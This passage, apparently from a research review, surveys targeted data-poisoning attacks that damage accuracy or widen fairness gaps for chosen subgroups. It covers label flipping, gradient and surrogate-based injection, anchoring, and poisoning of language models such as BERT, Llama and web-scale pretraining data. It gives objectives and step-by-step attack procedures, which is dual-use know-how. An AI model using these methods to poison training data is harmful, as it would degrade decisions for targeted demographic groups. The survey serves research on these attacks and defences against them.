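The largest replication covers annotated subgroups in census records, online comments and celebrity photographs. In 1,626 poisoning runs, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, flipped up to two-thirds of a subgroup's labels in the first two data sets, which gives the same ratio of wrong to right labels as injection at a rate of 2. This raised the error on one subgroup of 5,541 comments by an average of 79 points across models, but the average rise in the smallest subgroups of comments was only 4 points.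 Gupta and colleagues confirm that label flipping can harm groups that people would recognise, but their most damaging attacks needed far more access, since flipping two-thirds of 5,541 labels means changing about 3,700 existing records.

### The worst-hit subgroups and the rest

The table covers only the subgroups with the highest measured damage, out of as many as 100. Most subgroups were harmed less. The FeatureMatch attacks on UTKFace had at most 20 possible subgroups (five race labels by four age bands), so the ten worst-hit make up at least half. At a rate of 2, target damage averaged 14.4 points across those ten and reached 40 in the worst one. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that damage still varies widely between subgroups on UCI Adult under stronger attacks, which design the inputs as well as the labels.

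Picking the worst results after the fact also exaggerates them, because many subgroups have few test examples. Suppose an attack truly raised the error by 20 points in each of 100 subgroups, each with 30 test examples that the clean model classified perfectly. By chance, the worst of the 100 would typically show a rise of nearly 40 points. The averages over five or ten subgroups are also exaggerated, but less so.

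An attacker has to choose a target before seeing the results. One who doesn't care which subgroup is harmed could test the attack on the auxiliary data and choose the cluster that suffers most, but a different cluster may be the weakest in the victim's model. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group can't choose the target this way, so the average damage across subgroups is a better guide to what they could achieve.

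### Optimising the injected images

Label flipping leaves the inputs unchanged, but with images an attacker can also adjust the pixels to make each injected example more harmful. Jagielski and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on relabelled photographs from UTKFace. The first uses the influence formula to find the small pixel changes that would most increase the subgroup's loss, and applies them over 250 rounds. The second, which they call gradient optimisation, reduces the computation by leaving out the formula's Hessian. It treats the poisoned model as if it were one training step away from the clean one, and adjusts the pixels over 50 rounds so that this step would harm the subgroup as much as possible. They required valid pixel values but did not require the altered photographs to look natural.

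On the small face model, at a rate of 1, plain label flipping raised the error by an average of 8.4 points across ten selected subgroups, gradient optimisation by 15.5 and influence functions by 38.6. At a rate of 0.5, influence functions raised the error by 23.8 points, about twice as much as label flipping did with four times as many images. However, each influence-function attack took 5.4 hours, compared with about 40 seconds for gradient optimisation.

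On the large face model, gradient optimisation weakened the attack. At a rate of 1, label flipping caused 23.5 points of damage, while the optimised images caused 18.2. Jagielski and colleagues abandoned influence functions there because each attack would have taken more than a day. They attribute the failure to the known unreliability of influence estimates in deep networks.

This is partly because the small model's representations are fixed and only its final layer changes, so training amounts to logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, for which the approximation works well. Training the large model also changes its representations, so pixel changes that were harmful to the clean network may do little after thousands of further updates to all its layers.

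*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) largely overcomes this obstacle for a better-informed attacker. Its method, like MAGIC, works back through the whole training run, but it calculates how the final loss depends on each pixel of the poisoned images. An attacker allowed to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) reduced test accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limit. The attacker designed the images for a specially adjusted training procedure, but they still cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 92.8% to 82.6%.

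The attacker in this case knew the training set and the learning algorithm, and aimed to lower overall accuracy. In principle, the same attack could target a subgroup if the subgroup's loss replaced the overall loss. An attacker without that knowledge would have to run the calculation on auxiliary data, and the result might not carry over.

### When the attacker's network differs from the victim's

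In most of the ClusterMatch experiments, the attacker used the same kind of network as the victim to find clusters. To test how much this mattered, Jagielski and colleagues attacked the large CIFAR-10 network, a VGG-16, with clusters and relabelled images chosen using a ResNet-50 instead. At a rate of 1, average damage in the five worst-hit clusters dropped from 61.6 points to 15.7. Collateral damage was at most 2 points.

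A plausible reason is that the two networks group images differently. Images that form a tight cluster for ResNet-50 may be scattered among others for VGG-16, where correctly labelled neighbours protect them. It is harder to explain why target damage stayed between 15.5 and 16.6 points at every poisoning rate, both for the single worst cluster and for the average of the worst ten. An attack that depended on outnumbering correct labels should have become stronger as the rate rose from 0.5 to 2. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the victim's design helps the attacker a great deal, but gives a less certain estimate of the damage possible without that knowledge.

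### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on classifiers often assume more access than Jagielski and colleagues gave their outside attacker. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) targets trucks in a vehicle classifier, where trucks make up about 3% of the training examples. Flipping 48 labels from "truck" to "car", roughly one truck label in six and 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, although misclassifying almost all the trucks should have lowered it by up to 2.9 points. This may be because the clean model already mistook many trucks for something other than cars.

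*(A)iSpy* (2026) moves the attack into the training software. The attacker first trains a detector for the target subgroup, such as green cars. Malicious code in the training system then uses the detector to recognise members as they arrive and overwrites their labels, for example with "bird". The attacker does not need to change the stored data set, so checking it would not reveal the false labels.

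An outsider who can only publish material is still a realistic threat to language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that third parties can get poisoned text into web-scale training data in practical quantities. It also warns that saturating the available text may be easier in languages with little online material, much as poisoning a small subgroup takes fewer injected examples.

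The evidence on dialects is suggestive but inconsistent. Abbas and colleagues targeted African American Vernacular English by fine-tuning two Llama models, with one billion and three billion parameters. With 200 poisoned examples and about 4,000 clean ones, the larger model's toxicity score rose from 5.3 to 35.1 for prompts in the dialect, and from 0.8 to 4.5 for the same prompts in Standard American English. The smaller model's scores rose from 0.6 to 23.8 for the dialect and from 0.3 to 11.5 for Standard American English, a considerable increase for prompts the attack did not target.

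With 15,000 clean examples, the larger model scored 16.6 on the dialect after 50 poisoned examples, but 1.5 after 100 and 2.4 after 200, both below the clean model's score. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the smaller model scored 66.1 with 200 poisoned examples among 15,000. These irregular differences could come from chance variation between training runs, and repeated runs would be needed to tell.

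A larger study targets a task instead of a group of people. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models insert a chosen kind of item, such as a year or a country, whenever they wrote a poem. They fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The item appeared in 38.8% of poems on average across models and versions of the attack, and in 91.5% for the most successful combination. It appeared in only about 0.5% of answers on other tasks. The clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so the fine-tuning data contained no clean poems to counteract the poisoned ones. A dialect or demographic group would probably be harder to target if the data already included clean examples from it.

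The fine-tuning method also mattered. Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When Sun and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, average success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They suggest that a few poisoned examples have more relative weight when fewer parameters are trained. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which made each update smaller and could explain some or all of the drop.

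## Crafting examples to widen gaps between demographic groups

Target damage counts errors in either direction, so an attacker who wants one demographic group to do worse than another needs a different objective, such as widening a fairness gap while keeping overall accuracy steady. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that an attacker might bias loan decisions for profit, or make a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it.

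### Weighing the gap against accuracy

Write $\text{Gap}(f_p)$ for the poisoned model's fairness gap and $\text{Err}(f_p)$ for its overall error rate. The attacker looks for a set of injected examples $D_p$ that maximises

$$\text{Gap}(f_p) - w\,\text{Err}(f_p)$$

The weight $w$ sets how heavily the attacker penalizes lost accuracy. Suppose one set of examples would widen the gap by 20 points and raise the error rate by 2, and a second set would widen the gap by 30 and raise the error rate by 15. At $w = 0.5$ they score 19 and 22.5, so the attacker prefers the second set, which does more damage. At $w = 1$ they score 18 and 15, so the attacker prefers the first, which is less noticeable.

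A negative $w$ describes an attacker who wants to harm both fairness and accuracy, and several published attacks have this form. Mehrabi and colleagues maximise $\ell_{acc} + \lambda\,\ell_{fairness}$, where $\ell_{acc}$ is the model's ordinary loss and $\ell_{fairness}$ measures unfairness. A large $\lambda$ puts more weight on unfairness, but raising the model's ordinary loss still increases the objective.

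An attack can widen a gap a great deal while barely reducing accuracy, because both outcomes are almost equally likely for cases near the most accurate boundary, so changing those decisions adds few mistakes. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups. An attack makes the model approve 50 people in group a who each have a 45% chance of repaying, and reject 50 in group b who each have a 55% chance. Each changed decision adds 0.1 mistakes on average, so the model makes about 10 more mistakes and accuracy drops by about one percentage point. If group a already had the higher approval rate, the demographic parity gap widens by 20 percentage points.

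### Moving injected examples by gradient

A fairness gap counts decisions, so a tiny shift in the boundary usually leaves it unchanged, and an attacker can't use its slope to decide how to alter an example. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced it with a smooth substitute. They take a validation set, relabel every disadvantaged person as positive and every advantaged person as negative, and maximise the poisoned model's loss on those labels:

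$$\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{disadvantaged}} \ell(f_p(x_k), +1) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{advantaged}} \ell(f_p(x_j), -1)$$

This loss is high when the model rejects disadvantaged people and accepts advantaged ones. Here $\lambda$ is the number of disadvantaged people divided by the number of advantaged people, which gives the two groups equal weight. The formula has no accuracy term.

The attacker takes an existing example, flips its label, adds it to the training set and refits the model. The attacker then calculates how a small change in each of the example's features would affect the loss above. As in the influence formula, this calculation needs the inverse Hessian, because the features affect the loss by changing the fitted parameters. The attacker moves the example a small step in the most harmful direction, keeps its features within the range seen in the data, and repeats until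 the gain is negligible. The attacker flips the label first because an example that the model already classifies correctly may have a gradient of almost zero, which would stall the search at the start.

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a data set recording whether 6,167 defendants in Florida were rearrested within two years. The attack widened the gaps between groups and reduced accuracy modestly. It also worked when the attacker had only similar data and a substitute model. In this setting, however, results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell sharply once the injected examples passed about 20%. Examples designed against logistic regression transferred well to support vector machines and naive Bayes, but less well to decision trees and random forests. An attack designed only to cause errors affected fairness much less.

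The "influence attack on fairness" of Mehrabi and colleagues uses a different substitute, the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary:

$$\ell_{fairness} = q(1-q)\,(m_{adv} - m_{dis})$$

This is the covariance when group membership is coded as 1 for advantaged people and 0 for disadvantaged people. Here $q$ is the advantaged share of the data, and $m_{adv}$ and $m_{dis}$ are the two groups' average signed distances from the boundary, positive on the approval side. The value is large when advantaged people lie further towards approval than disadvantaged people. The attacker starts with one advantaged example labelled positive and one disadvantaged example labelled negative, adjusts both using gradients, and injects many copies.

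On COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, this attack widened the gaps between men and women more than any other method tested. Raising $\lambda$ widened the gaps further, while at low values the attack behaved like an ordinary attack on accuracy. The difference was large when there were as many injected examples as clean ones, and small when there were a tenth as many.

### Anchoring

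Mehrabi and colleagues' other method, the anchoring attack, needs no gradients. The attacker picks a target from the clean data and injects examples close to it that have the same group but the opposite label. The targets are advantaged people with negative labels and disadvantaged people with positive ones. The attacker can pick them at random or choose "popular" targets, which have many neighbours with the same group and label, so that each injected example affects more people.

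For example, eight loan applicants might each be described by two numbers. The first reflects their finances, and the second, such as a neighbourhood score, differs between the groups.

| Group | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 2) and (3, 2) | (−1, 2) and (−3, 2) |
| b | (1, −2) and (3, −2) | (−1, −2) and (−3, −2) |

A simple classifier averages the points with each label and gives a new applicant the label of the nearer average. The averages are (2, 0) for "repay" and (−2, 0) for "default", so the model approves anyone whose first number is above 0. It classifies all eight applicants correctly, and every fairness gap is zero.

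The attacker now injects two copies of group a's defaulter at (−1, 2), labelled "repay", and two copies of group b's repayer at (1, −2), labelled "default". The averages move to (1, 2/3) and (−1, −2/3), and the model approves an applicant when

$$x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 > 0$$

The cut-off for the first number is now −4/3 in group a and 4/3 in group b. The model approves three of the four applicants in group a and one of the four in group b, so the demographic parity gap is 50 points, as are the gaps in true and false positive rates. Accuracy falls by 25 points, to 75% in both groups, because the clean labels near the boundary were all predictable. The same tilt would reduce accuracy less if the labels there were more mixed.

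Mehrabi and colleagues set the distance from the target to zero in their experiments, so the injected points were essentially copies of the target with flipped labels, adjusted where necessary to pass an outlier filter. Anchoring usually widened the gaps more than an attack using Solans and colleagues' loss and generally did little harm to accuracy.

Two teams tried to replicate this work, with mixed results, and both titled their papers *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the results from the original paper alone and had difficulty even with its code, but their partial reimplementation supported three of its five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues found that both attacks affected fairness and that $\lambda$ controlled the trade-off with accuracy. They also showed that reversing the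 sign of $\lambda$ shifts the bias in the opposite direction, so the same method can narrow an existing gap.

### Using a surrogate model to choose examples

The Proportional Fairness Attack, which *Adversarial Bias* introduced in November 2025, also needs no gradients, so it can target non-differentiable models such as decision trees. It tries to make the model predict from group membership alone, approving every advantaged person and rejecting every disadvantaged one. The demographic parity gap and the equalized-odds gap would both be 100 percentage points.

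The design comes from naive Bayes, a classifier that scores each label by multiplying the label's frequency, the frequency of the person's group among examples with that label, and the frequency of each of the person's other features among those examples. Suppose the attacker injects advantaged people labelled positive and disadvantaged people labelled negative, keeps the two labels equally common overall, and spreads the other features evenly across both labels. As the number of injected examples grows, only group membership still distinguishes the labels. The paper proves that predictions eventually follow group membership exactly, but the proof allows an unlimited number of injected examples.

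With a limited budget, the attacker chooses real examples by using a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the victim's:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean data and any examples injected so far.
2. Decide which group to add to next. For each group, subtract the share of the training set made up of its negatives from the share made up of its positives. Choose the group whose next batch would make the two results differ more.
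3. Find members of that group whose predictions run against the attacker's aim, meaning advantaged people whom the surrogate rejects or disadvantaged people whom it approves. If there are none, generate people with random features.
4. Inject copies of these people, labelled positive if they are advantaged and negative if they are disadvantaged. Some of these labels are true, because the surrogate may have misjudged the person.
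5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker builds 100 candidate sets in this way and keeps the one with the best score on held-out data. The score is

$$G + uA + v\min(A, 0)$$

where $G$ and $A$ are the proportional changes in unfairness and accuracy, and the weights $u$ and $v$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments. If accuracy falls, both weights apply, so a 10% fall cancels a 10% rise in unfairness. This penalty is weaker than it looks. If the clean gap is 20 points, widening it to 80 is a 300% rise, whereas accuracy can't fall by more than 100%.

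The experiments used the same three data sources as Mehrabi and colleagues, with 800 to 5,771 training examples and gender as the group attribute. They covered four kinds of victim model, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, and compared the new attack with both versions of anchoring. The table shows the published results in percentage points, averaged over the three data sets. The anchoring figures are for random targets, with the attacker also choosing the candidate set that was most unfair.

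| Victim model | New attack: rise in equalized-odds gap | New attack: fall in accuracy | Anchoring: rise in equalized-odds gap | Anchoring: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 68 | 41 | 37 | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 25 | 49 | 11 |
| Decision tree | 76 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 41 | 16 | 4 | 5 |

The new attack outperformed anchoring most clearly on decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, where anchoring barely worked. On naive Bayes and logistic regression, anchoring widened the gap less than the new attack did, but widened it more per point of accuracy lost. The new attack reached the maximum equalized-odds gap in four of the twelve combinations of model and data set, and anchoring never did.

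These figures come from injecting as many examples as the clean training set contained, although the paper's abstract describes a small fraction of injected data and preserved performance. An attack that fully reaches its goal also cannot preserve accuracy. By the group proportions in the paper, a model that predicted from gender alone would be right for about 62% of the German credit examples, 59% of the drug survey and 51% of COMPAS. The naive Bayes model for German credit lost 41 points of accuracy, a drop its owner would notice. That leaves it at 59% at best, while always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 70% of the time. The paper also plots results for smaller budgets, where the new attack still generally widened the gaps most. It leaves for future work how well the attack performs when the surrogate differs from the victim's model and whether it works on models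 trained to be fair.

### How a fairness constraint can help an attacker

Training a model under a fairness constraint means minimising the loss while keeping a chosen gap between groups on the training data below a limit. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that such a constraint can make the model easier to poison, because treating groups equally gives each member of a small group more weight.

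Suppose a lender's training set has 900 people in group a, half of whom repay, and 100 in group b, of whom 20 repay. A model classifies all of them correctly. The attacker then adds 20 examples to group b that look exactly like its defaulters but are labeled "repay". An unconstrained model still rejects everyone who looks like a defaulter, because the 80 real defaulters outnumber the 20 injected examples. It therefore makes no mistakes on clean data.

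Suppose the model must now have equal true positive rates in both groups. In the poisoned training set, group b appears to have 40 repayers, and the model approves only 20 of them, so the group's rate is 50%. The model can satisfy the constraint by lowering group a's rate to 50% as well, which means rejecting 225 people who would repay. Injecting 20 examples, or 2% of the clean set, has then caused 225 mistakes. The rates are equal on the poisoned training data, but on clean data they are 50% in group a and 100% in group b, a gap of 50 points.

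In Chang and colleagues' attacks, the attacker scores every candidate example at each step by its loss plus a weight times the fairness gap that would result from injecting many copies of it. The attacker then injects the candidate with the highest score and updates a surrogate model. In adversarial sampling, the attacker can only choose from correctly labelled real examples, while in adversarial labelling the attacker can also flip the labels. The attacks are meant to lower the accuracy of a fair model, but they also widen the gap.

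The table shows equalized-odds gaps between racial groups, in percentage points, for logistic regression on COMPAS, measured on clean test data. The attacker injected one example for every ten clean ones, and each attack is the strongest version reported for that model.

| Training data | No constraint | Gap limited to 10 | Gap limited to 1 | Gap of 0 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
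| Adversarial sampling | 26 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Adversarial labelling | 28 | 28 | 39 | 55 |

The more strictly a model's gap on the training data was limited, the wider its gap on the test data. Most of the injected examples came from the smallest combination of group and label, Black defendants with a positive label. Unconstrained models effectively ignored these examples and got almost all of them wrong, while a model with a 1-point limit classified about 20% of them correctly. When twice as many examples were injected, that share rose to about 40%, and the fair models were hardly more accurate than always giving the same answer.

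In these experiments, Chang and colleagues removed hard-to-classify examples from the clean training and test sets but left them available for injection. This favoured the attacker, who could inject correctly labelled but misleading examples that the clean data lacked.

### How far the conflict holds

*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) used a similar arrangement of the COMPAS data and found that the conflict depends on the definition of fairness. Its attack adds examples one at a time and scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the model's loss and the fairness gap. It calculates the gap with all previously injected examples included, rather than with many hypothetical copies of one candidate. The attacker can choose and relabel examples, and can also change one of an example's features. Generating the examples took 9 to 17 seconds, compared with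 at least 19 minutes for three established attacks on accuracy.

Van and colleagues put all the weight on fairness, injected one correctly labelled example for every ten clean ones, and tightened the limit on the training gap from 12 points to 5. Under equalized odds, tightening the limit narrowed a clean model's test gap from 10.8 points to 8.2 but widened a poisoned model's from 12.6 to 18.5. Under demographic parity, the poisoned model's gap narrowed from 19.5 points to 9.9, almost the same as the clean model's. The attacker could still do harm by changing features, which left a gap of 15.9 points at the 5-point limit. Van and colleagues report no unconstrained model, so their results show the effect of tightening a constraint but not whether having one is worse than having none.

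The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Van and colleagues ran Chang and colleagues' sampling attack on a support vector machine with exact equalized odds, the gap was 15.6 points, far below the 53 in the table. Van and colleagues may have used the weaker of the attack's two algorithms, which gave a gap of 25 points in Chang and colleagues' original experiments.

Theory supports the distinction between definitions. In 2021, Konstantinov and Lampert proved that under demographic parity or equal true positive rates, even a small amount of poison can force a large loss of accuracy on some data sets with unequal groups. Their result applies to a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of classifiers. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, replied that a learner can do better by making some decisions at random.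 Their learner follows the ordinary classifier most of the time and otherwise approves people with a fixed probability, which can differ between groups. If the attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the data, the worst-case loss of accuracy depends on the constraint:

| Constraint | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to $\alpha$, as without any constraint |
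| Equal true positive rates | Proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalized odds | Can be large however small $\alpha$ is |

The lending example helps explain these differences. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, so the 20 injected people only lower group b's apparent approval rate from 20% to 17%, and the learner can compensate by approving about four more people in group b. When only true positive rates must be equal, the learner can approve everyone in group b, which causes 80 mistakes, instead of rejecting half of group a's repayers, which causes 225. Approving everyone in group b can never cause more mistakes than there are people in that small group. Equalized odds rules out this option because approving all of group b's defaulters would require approving all 450 of group a's defaulters too.

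Blum and colleagues assume unlimited data and a classifier that is given each person's group. The law might bar a lender from using that information, and the lender might also struggle to justify deciding some applications by lottery.

Practical defences have a weaker record. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an attack that altered 3.2% of an artificial data set made the output significantly unfair even with FR-Train and Err-Tol, two training methods meant to be both fair and robust. The problem also arises in federated learning, where participants train on their own private data and send in model updates. Rance and Svoboda report in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* that federated training methods designed to resist attacks often produce unfair models, even when combined with methods meant to increase fairness. *Fairis* (2026) proposes limiting each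 participant's influence when updates are combined. It cites an earlier attack that increased disparity by 90% and was not contained by an existing fairness method.

### A wider gap or a worse result

A wider gap does not necessarily mean that the disadvantaged group is worse off. Suppose a clean model approves 60% of group a and 50% of group b. An attack could widen the gap from 10 points to 30 in any of these ways:

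| Approval rate in group a | Approval rate in group b | Change for group b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Fewer approvals |
| 80% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 60% | More approvals |

Something like the last case occurred in Solans and colleagues' artificial data. Their attack widened the gap mainly by making the model approve more unqualified people in the advantaged group, while the model wrongly rejected fewer qualified people in the disadvantaged group. On COMPAS, both groups' rates moved in the direction the attacker wanted, with more wrongful rejections in the disadvantaged group and more undeserved approvals in the advantaged one.

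Fairness constraints can also shift the harm to the larger group, as in the lending example. When Chang and colleagues poisoned COMPAS, the constrained models lost more accuracy on white defendants, who made up 61% of the training data, while the unconstrained model lost more on Black defendants.

Which group is ahead can depend on the fairness measure. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, studied this without poisoning, in small neural networks trained to predict income. Adding a demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 18.3 points to 10.0, with men still ahead. But the gap in true positive rates reversed, from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 points in women's. They recommend checking each group's rates separately, since a gap can also narrow when the better-off group does worse.

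For some attackers, it hardly matters whether they widen a gap by harming one group or by favoring the other, since a wide gap in either direction would discredit an agency's model. For the people affected, how much this difference matters depends on what the model allocates. If a lender has a fixed sum to lend, extra approvals in group a leave less money for group b, even when the model treats group b as before.

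## Why some subgroups are easier to poison than others

The same attack, at the same poisoning rate, can ruin a model's accuracy on one subgroup and barely affect it on another. Researchers have proposed several explanations. A small subgroup has few correct labels for the attacker to outnumber, and a small shift in the decision boundary changes the model's predictions for a subgroup near it. If a model can easily distinguish a subgroup from the rest of the data, it can learn false labels for that subgroup alone, and a model with more parameters can do this more easily. The damage might also depend on the number of poisoned examples the attacker adds, regardless of their share of the data.

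### What it costs a model to get a subgroup wrong

Let $f$ be the model trained on the clean set $D$, and let $g$ be a target model, one that misclassifies as much of the subgroup as the attacker wants. Write $T$ for a model's total loss over a set of examples. Once the attacker adds the examples $D_p$, $g$ fits the training data better than $f$ only if

$$T(f; D_p) - T(g; D_p) > T(g; D) - T(f; D)$$

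The right-hand side is the loss difference, which measures how much worse $g$ fits the clean data. The injected examples have to make up for this difference. If each one contributes at most $m$ to the left-hand side, the attacker needs more examples than the loss difference divided by $m$.

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a credit score above 50, and a subgroup of 20 people who would repay have scores from 51 to 54. If nobody else has scores in that range, raising the cut-off to 55 adds 20 mistakes. Each mistake adds 1 to the loss, so the attacker must inject at least 21 examples. If 300 other people who would repay also have scores in that range, raising the cut-off adds 320 mistakes, and the attacker must inject at least 321 examples. The subgroup's size, its distance from the boundary, and the clean model's perfect accuracy on it are the same in both cases.

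In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans tested the idea on linear support vector machines, which have straight decision boundaries. They looked for the smallest set of injected examples that would make a model misclassify half of a subgroup. Their difficulty score is the size of that set divided by the size of the whole clean training set. Their attack starts from a target model and adds examples that move the trained model towards it. For one subgroup, a target that fitted the clean data well required 87 injected examples, while one that fitted it less well required 647, so they tried many targets and kept the smallest successful attack.

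The first experiment used 1,430 artificial data sets that varied in the distance between the two classes and the share of random labels. Each data set was split into 16 clusters, and the negative examples in each cluster formed a subgroup. In 12,317 of these subgroups, the clean model was right often enough for an attack to be necessary. Most subgroups were easy to poison when the clean model's overall accuracy was 70% or lower. When the classes were far apart, difficulty varied much more between subgroups. In one such data set, the amount of poison needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set's size.

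Rose and colleagues compared difficulty with the loss difference, the subgroup's size, and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the subgroup. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. They found the same on UCI Adult, the census data set, where they defined subgroups by up to three attributes and attacked the lower earners in each. Of 4,338 subgroups, 2,736 required an attack.

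Two of these subgroups were women in clerical jobs who differed only in their census category for relationship status. The subgroups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Poisoning the "not in family" subgroup required injecting about 1,100 examples (7% of the training set), compared with about 310 (2%) for the "unmarried" subgroup. Some of this variation comes from people who share the subgroup's attributes but earn more than $50,000, because their genuine labels already move the model's predictions in the direction the attacker wants. But difficulty varied widely even among subgroups of similar size with about the same share of high earners.

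The correlation with the loss difference is partly built into the experiment, because the attack steers training towards the same target models that Rose and colleagues use to calculate the loss difference. Using the loss difference as a predictor also requires finding a good target model, which is much of the work of planning an attack. The weak predictive power of size and clean accuracy, which are far easier to measure, is still informative. Attacks on single inputs also vary in difficulty. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted test examples by how easy they are to poison, using only information from the clean model. They argue that average success rates over random targets hide this variation.

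### Model capacity and subgroup size

Larger networks can bend their decision boundaries around a subgroup, which reduces the loss difference. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this makes larger models more vulnerable by comparing models of different sizes in their label-flipping experiments. They used logistic regression and several neural networks on census records, four versions of the language model BERT on online comments, and three image classifiers with 11 to 45 million parameters on celebrity photographs.

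With two wrong labels for every correct one, target damage in the largest model was 89% higher than in the smallest for census records, 45% higher for comments and 22% higher for photographs. With equal numbers of wrong and correct labels, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero.

Model capacity mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. For example, flipping two-thirds of the labels in a subgroup of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists raised the error by 2 points in the smallest BERT model and by 82 points in a larger one. In the largest subgroups of comments, damage differed by only about 2 points between models, because there were enough false labels to move even a low-capacity model's decision boundary. The smallest subgroups suffered little damage in any model. Size and capacity did not fully explain the results, since damage to a subgroup of 3,111 toxic comments about Black people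 differed by up to 22 points between models.

Gupta and colleagues found that larger subgroups were generally harmed more, whereas Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation with size. Rose and colleagues counted the examples needed to reach a fixed error rate, while Gupta and colleagues fixed the ratio of wrong to correct labels, so they flipped about 209 labels in the subgroup of 314 comments but thousands in the largest ones.

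Small subgroups can also be vulnerable. The clusters of CIFAR-10 images that Jagielski and colleagues' attacks harmed most had fewer than 200 training images each. But the network represented the images in each cluster similarly, while comments with the same annotation may have little else in common.

Gupta and colleagues explain the effect of capacity by proposing that larger models have more "local dependence", meaning that their prediction for one member of a subgroup depends more on how they treat the rest. In the extreme case, the model predicts each subgroup's majority label. Gupta and colleagues did not measure local dependence in their trained networks, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

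They also found that the damage depended on the type of data. For subgroups that made up about 3% of the training set, the damage reached about 80 points on census records, 35 on comments and 25 on photographs. They suggest that this is because census records have fields for sex and ethnicity, whereas an image classifier has to infer attributes such as age from pixels.

### Seventeen groups of X-ray patients

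Kulkarni and colleagues compared demographic groups in their attack on pneumonia detection. They used 26,684 chest X-rays and repeated the experiment with five splits, each with about 18,500 images for training, 2,700 for validation and 5,520 for testing. Their 17 target groups were the two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group, they flipped 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive labels.

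They gave each group a vulnerability score $\nu$ based on its miss rate, the share of pneumonia cases that the model fails to detect. At each flip rate $r$, they subtracted the overall miss rate from the group's, and then fitted a logistic curve to the differences:

$$\text{difference} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + \nu r)}}$$

A larger $\nu$ means the group falls behind faster as the attacker flips more labels. The curve stays between 0 and 1, but the differences can be negative, so the scores are better for ranking groups than for judging the size of the harm. The table shows scores on the original test set and on two outside collections, CheXpert (191,023 images) and MIMIC (230,711 images).

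| Targeted group | Original test set | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20 to 40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60 to 80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

On the original test set, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 the least. Kulkarni and colleagues found the same with two other network designs. Women scored as more vulnerable than men with the original network, but less vulnerable with both of the others. The harm to patients under 20 did not carry over to the outside collections, which contain no children.

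A group with a high score also does not necessarily end up far worse off than others. When Kulkarni and colleagues flipped half the positive labels of patients under 20, the group's miss rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate. With three-quarters flipped, it was 5 points above. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Estimates for small groups were unreliable. Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their main results because the test set had only about 50 images of them. Among groups defined by both age and sex, males under 20 had the highest score (3.16) and females under 20 the lowest (−0.18). Attacking females under 20 gave males under 20 a score of 1.99, so the false labels seem to have harmed the males instead. With only 137 test images of females under 20, and fewer still with pneumonia, this result could be due to chance.

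The study cannot settle whether small groups are more vulnerable. On the published score, vulnerability rose slightly with group size, but the correlation (0.34) was not statistically significant. On two alternative scores that Kulkarni and colleagues tried, vulnerability fell steeply with size (correlations of −0.87 and −0.89). Comparing a group with an overall rate that includes it also understates the harm to large groups. If a group accounts for a share $s$ of the pneumonia cases, its difference from the overall rate is only $1-s$ times its difference from everyone else. A 20-point difference from everyone else would appear as 19 points for a group with 5% of the cases and as 11 points for one with 45%.

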